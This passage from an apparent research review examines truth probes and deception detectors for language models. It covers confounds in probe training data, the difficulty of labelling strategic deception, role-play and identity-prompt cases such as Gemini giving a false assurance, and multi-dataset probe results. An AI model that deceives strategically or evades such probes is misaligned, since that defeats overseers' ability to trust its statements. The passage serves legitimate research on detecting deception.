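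To study this third possibility, they wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Two-class probes could abstain when the evidence didn't favour exactly one answer, but in tests on 16 models they often confidently classified these statements as true or false. Probes trained with "neither" as a third class did much better, and their directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites.

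This is good evidence that a two-class probe can give confident scores where the model has no relevant knowledge. It is weaker evidence that the third class represents a lack of truth value, because every statement in that class contained invented names, and a probe could learn to detect unfamiliar names instead. Testing statements about familiar subjects with no settled answer, such as claims about who is the best baseball player of all time, would help separate the two explanations.

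### Labels for deception

The problem is more serious for deception because the label depends on what the model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system tries to achieve something by causing a false belief.

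A misleading answer may be only a learned reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice doesn't necessarily intend Alice to believe them. To show that a model is misleading someone strategically, researchers would need to vary the situation and test whether the model adapts its behaviour to what the listener believes.

Role-play creates a different ambiguity, because a model that writes a lying character may not be trying to deceive the reader. In one test, the prompt casts the model as a secret agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it surrounded the dialogue with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice, as if writing a story.

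A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make it give up that identity. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They think the first prompt probably changed the model's belief about itself, so labelling its answers as lies would be a mistake.

A model's written reasoning can sometimes resolve these questions, since it may include a stated intent to deceive. But labels based on such statements introduce a new confound, because every example labelled deceptive then contains explicit discussion of deception, and a probe could detect that discussion instead. Researchers can avoid the question of intent by looking only for statements the model knows to be false, but they still have to establish what the model believes in that context.

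### What varied training data can add

Researchers who are more optimistic about truth probes can reply that few properties go along with truth in every kind of data. Suppose the difference in means on dataset k is t + cₖ, where t is a shared truth direction and cₖ is the effect of that dataset's confounds. Averaging over K datasets gives

t + (1/K) Σ cₖ.

If the confounds all have length c and point in unrelated directions, their average over K datasets has a length of about c/√K. With 41 datasets, this is less than a sixth of c. Adding more examples from the same dataset only makes the estimate of t + cₖ more precise, so it doesn't shrink the confound.

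Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this idea in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. A hyperplane is the flat boundary that a linear probe draws between true and false. They first trained a logistic regression probe only on TruthfulQA, using Llama-2-7B-chat. The probe was 82% accurate on new examples from that benchmark but averaged 54% on eight other datasets.

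Surface leakage in TruthfulQA suggests one reason. If the floor is the six features' accuracy of 68.9%, the probe covered only about 43% of the gap between that and a perfect score. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of the benchmark.

Liu and colleagues then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on three kinds absent from training: answering short questions, summarising, and completing sentences. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

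| Model | Asking the model | Probability of the answer | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 64.8 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 72.7 | 66.1 | 72.6 | 73.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.1 | 64.3 | 72.2 | 77.1 |

The variety of training data mattered more than the amount, as the formula would predict. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, while 10 examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. The probes also beat the probability baseline on average, so they were probably detecting more than how likely each answer was. More recent studies by Ying and colleagues and by von Klinski and colleagues also found gains from varied training data.

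These results make it less likely that successful truth probes depend on a confound peculiar to one dataset, but they don't rule out one that many datasets share. For most of the tasks without ready-made wrong answers, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write convincing ones, while the correct answers came from the original data. A probe could therefore learn to distinguish GPT-4's text from the original text. That can't explain all the results, because the difference-in-means probe on Llama-2-7B-chat also reached 73% on Story Cloze and 71% on COPA, which come with their own wrong answers. But Liu and colleagues reported no text-only baseline for their 49 datasets, and they left steering and ablation to future work.

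Averaging can't remove rival properties like "true and verifiable" either. Such a property agrees with the label in every dataset people can check, so it would remain at full strength in the formula however many datasets researchers added.
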